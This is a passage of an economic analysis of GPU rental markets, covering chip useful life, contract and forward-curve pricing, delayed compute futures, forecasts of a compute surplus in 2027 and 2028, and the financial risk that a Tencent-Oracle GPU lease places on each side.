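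Stephen Balaban of Lambda says that the critics have been "completely wrong". In an interview quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, he says that Lambda still has GPUs in its fleet that it has fully written off in its accounts. Balaban has a commercial interest in old chips, but he should know whether they still work. That doesn't mean they still earn much. Electricity for an H100 costs about 14 cents an hour, so an owner with spare power would keep one running at a rent of 50 cents, long after it had stopped being a good investment. An owner who is short of power might replace it sooner, because a newer chip earns more from the same supply.

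MBI Deep Dives makes a good objection to both camps, that a chip's useful life depends on demand as much as on the hardware. Old GPUs would have rented for much less in 2026 without coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Nobody selling compute in 2023 could have known those tools were coming, and sellers still don't know what will affect demand next.

### What long-term prices imply

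The fixed price of a long contract partly reflects what both sides expect later rents to be. Nishball and colleagues put the rent for a GB300 at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year one. Six consecutive one-year contracts would average $4.00 if the rent fell by about 22% a year. Some of the gap is a discount for commitment, so providers probably expected a smaller fall.

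Nvidia deliberately bases its guarantees on more pessimistic prices. It promises some neoclouds that it will rent their chips at preset prices for six years if they can't find other customers. In return, it takes a share of any rent above those prices. In the article's example, which is at the low end of the range, the guaranteed price starts at $3.68 and averages $2.36. A neocloud that had to rely on the guarantee would make no profit or a small loss, but could still repay its lenders. Tencent's price of $1.60 is even lower, which is another reason to doubt that Tencent was renting Blackwells.

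Silicon Data's forward curve of future rents comes from the prices of contracts of different lengths. For example, if a one-year contract costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.20, the second year must cost $2.00. In *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*, Salas suggests watching how the curve moves as companies announce more spending. If forward rents fall at the same time, supply may be catching up with demand.

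*Silicon Data brings transparency to future GPU prices for enterprise CFOs* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that in April the curve showed long contracts were not always cheaper than renting on demand. Some customers were paying extra to be sure of getting chips later. In mid-2026, however, John Arnold, a former energy trader on Meta's board, called compute "backwardated", meaning that prices for later delivery are below today's. Both can be true if customers expected a shortage for some months and cheaper chips after that.

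The curve has two weaknesses as a guide to Tencent's lease. It covers only 36 months, according to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, so it leaves out the lease's last two years, when a fixed rent is most likely to be too high. It also excludes the biggest companies' private contracts, as Semafor noted in May.

A futures market would be better evidence, because traders would have money at stake. CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, planned to launch contracts on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October. These would let a cloud company that feared a fall in rents sell futures and use any gain to make up for the lost income.

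According to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026), the launch didn't happen because the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) extended its review by at least 60 days, and trading is unlikely before early 2027. The CFTC was worried that rental prices aren't transparent and that a few large suppliers could manipulate them. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's Terry Duffy had already complained about the long review, since Kalshi offered a similar product.

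Even an active futures market might predict GPU rents less well than oil futures predict oil prices, because traders can't store unused GPU-hours the way they store oil. Storing oil when it is cheap and selling it later ties today's price to next year's.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The most detailed forecast of a surplus comes from Dolphin Research (2026), in *云厂商AI利润率提升逻辑分析*. Measuring computing capacity by power use, the firm expects the large cloud companies to have about 73 gigawatts to rent out in 2028 and customers to want about 57, including 26 for AI. It expects demand to fall relative to supply, from 93% in 2026 to 78% in 2028, and says rents could then turn from a premium to a discount.

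The result depends on how fast AI companies grow. Dolphin Research assumes that the two leading model companies will each have $250 billion of revenue in 2030, and that their growth will drop below 50% a year from 2028. If AI demand in 2028 were 44% higher than Dolphin assumes, the market would be as tight as in 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly fivefold in the first four months of 2026, so an error of that size wouldn't be surprising, though demand could also be lower than assumed.

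SemiAnalysis changed its view during the year. In March it thought rents were more likely to rise than fall, and it had seen some customers renewing H100 contracts through 2028. By October it saw a modest surplus of GPUs and a risk of too many data centres in 2028, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩 2028年数据中心就过剩了* (2026). Rents could be high despite the October surplus because chips had become easier to get than the power to run them, and a chip without power can't be rented. If data centres catch up by 2028, the unpowered chips will reach the market.

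Supply is set to grow. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks should overtake its Blackwell racks during 2027, and Nishball and colleagues expect annual spending on AI chips and data centres to be well above $2 trillion in 2028. But they named financing as one of the main obstacles, and lenders became more cautious that autumn. If fewer projects get loans, rents could stay high for longer.

*Compute Trading*, an investment newsletter, says that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon have already reserved most of Nvidia's Blackwell allocation through 2027. Even if this is accurate, it is weak evidence for high rents, because these companies rent out many of the chips they buy and can rent out more if their own plans fall short. The critic Ed Zitron, quoted by ARPU, saw Meta's talk of leasing out its computing power as a sign that it had overbuilt. ARPU replied that rents were still rising, but Blackwell rents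 had stopped rising by late November.

One concrete price for 2027 is the about $5 an hour that SpaceX was asking for Anthropic's old H200s. That was below the going rate but still three times what Tencent agreed to pay.

A surplus that began in 2028 might come too late to make the lease a bad deal overall. If the H100's rent stayed at $2.80 for two years and then fell by 34% a year, it would average about $1.89 over the five years. Tencent would pay more than the market rate in the last two years, but its earlier savings would more than cover the difference. The rent would have to halve every year from the third year on to bring the average down to $1.60.

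### Who would bear the loss?

Tencent would bear most of the loss during the lease, because its rent was fixed. On the break-even path, where the market rate falls to $0.73 in the fifth year, it would pay about $760 million more that year than it would at the market rate. Rivals that had waited could run the same models for less than half the cost.

Tencent would also have less reason to abandon the lease than a tenant who had paid nothing upfront. With 30% already paid, the remaining instalments come to about $1.12 per GPU-hour. Even if Tencent could leave, it would save money only if it could rent the same chips elsewhere for less than that.

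Oracle would keep its contracted income for five years no matter how far rents fell, as long as Tencent kept paying, but it gave up the chance to charge more if rents rose. Nishball and colleagues report that most lenders would finance GPUs only if the borrower had a long contract with a financially strong customer, and that a leading neocloud without one would pay about four percentage points more in interest.

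Oracle's risk would begin in 2031, when it got back 100,000 five-year-old chips. On a six-year depreciation schedule, chips that cost $35,000 would still be worth about $5,800 each in its accounts, or $580 million in total, which is modest next to a $7 billion lease. Oracle would have to write off any of that it couldn't recover. In 2026, Oracle's customers were renewing contracts for GPUs, most of them at least four years old, at higher rents than before, but a surplus of chips could end that.

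The cancellation means Oracle faces this risk about five years earlier. If the chips are H100s and Oracle can rent them out at $2.80, it will earn more than it would have at Tencent's $1.60 unless rents fall by more than 28% a year. But the chips are in South-East Asia, where the November export rule has shut out many of the most likely customers. If Oracle has to start at $2.00, a fall of just over 11% a year would leave it worse off than it would have been with Tencent.
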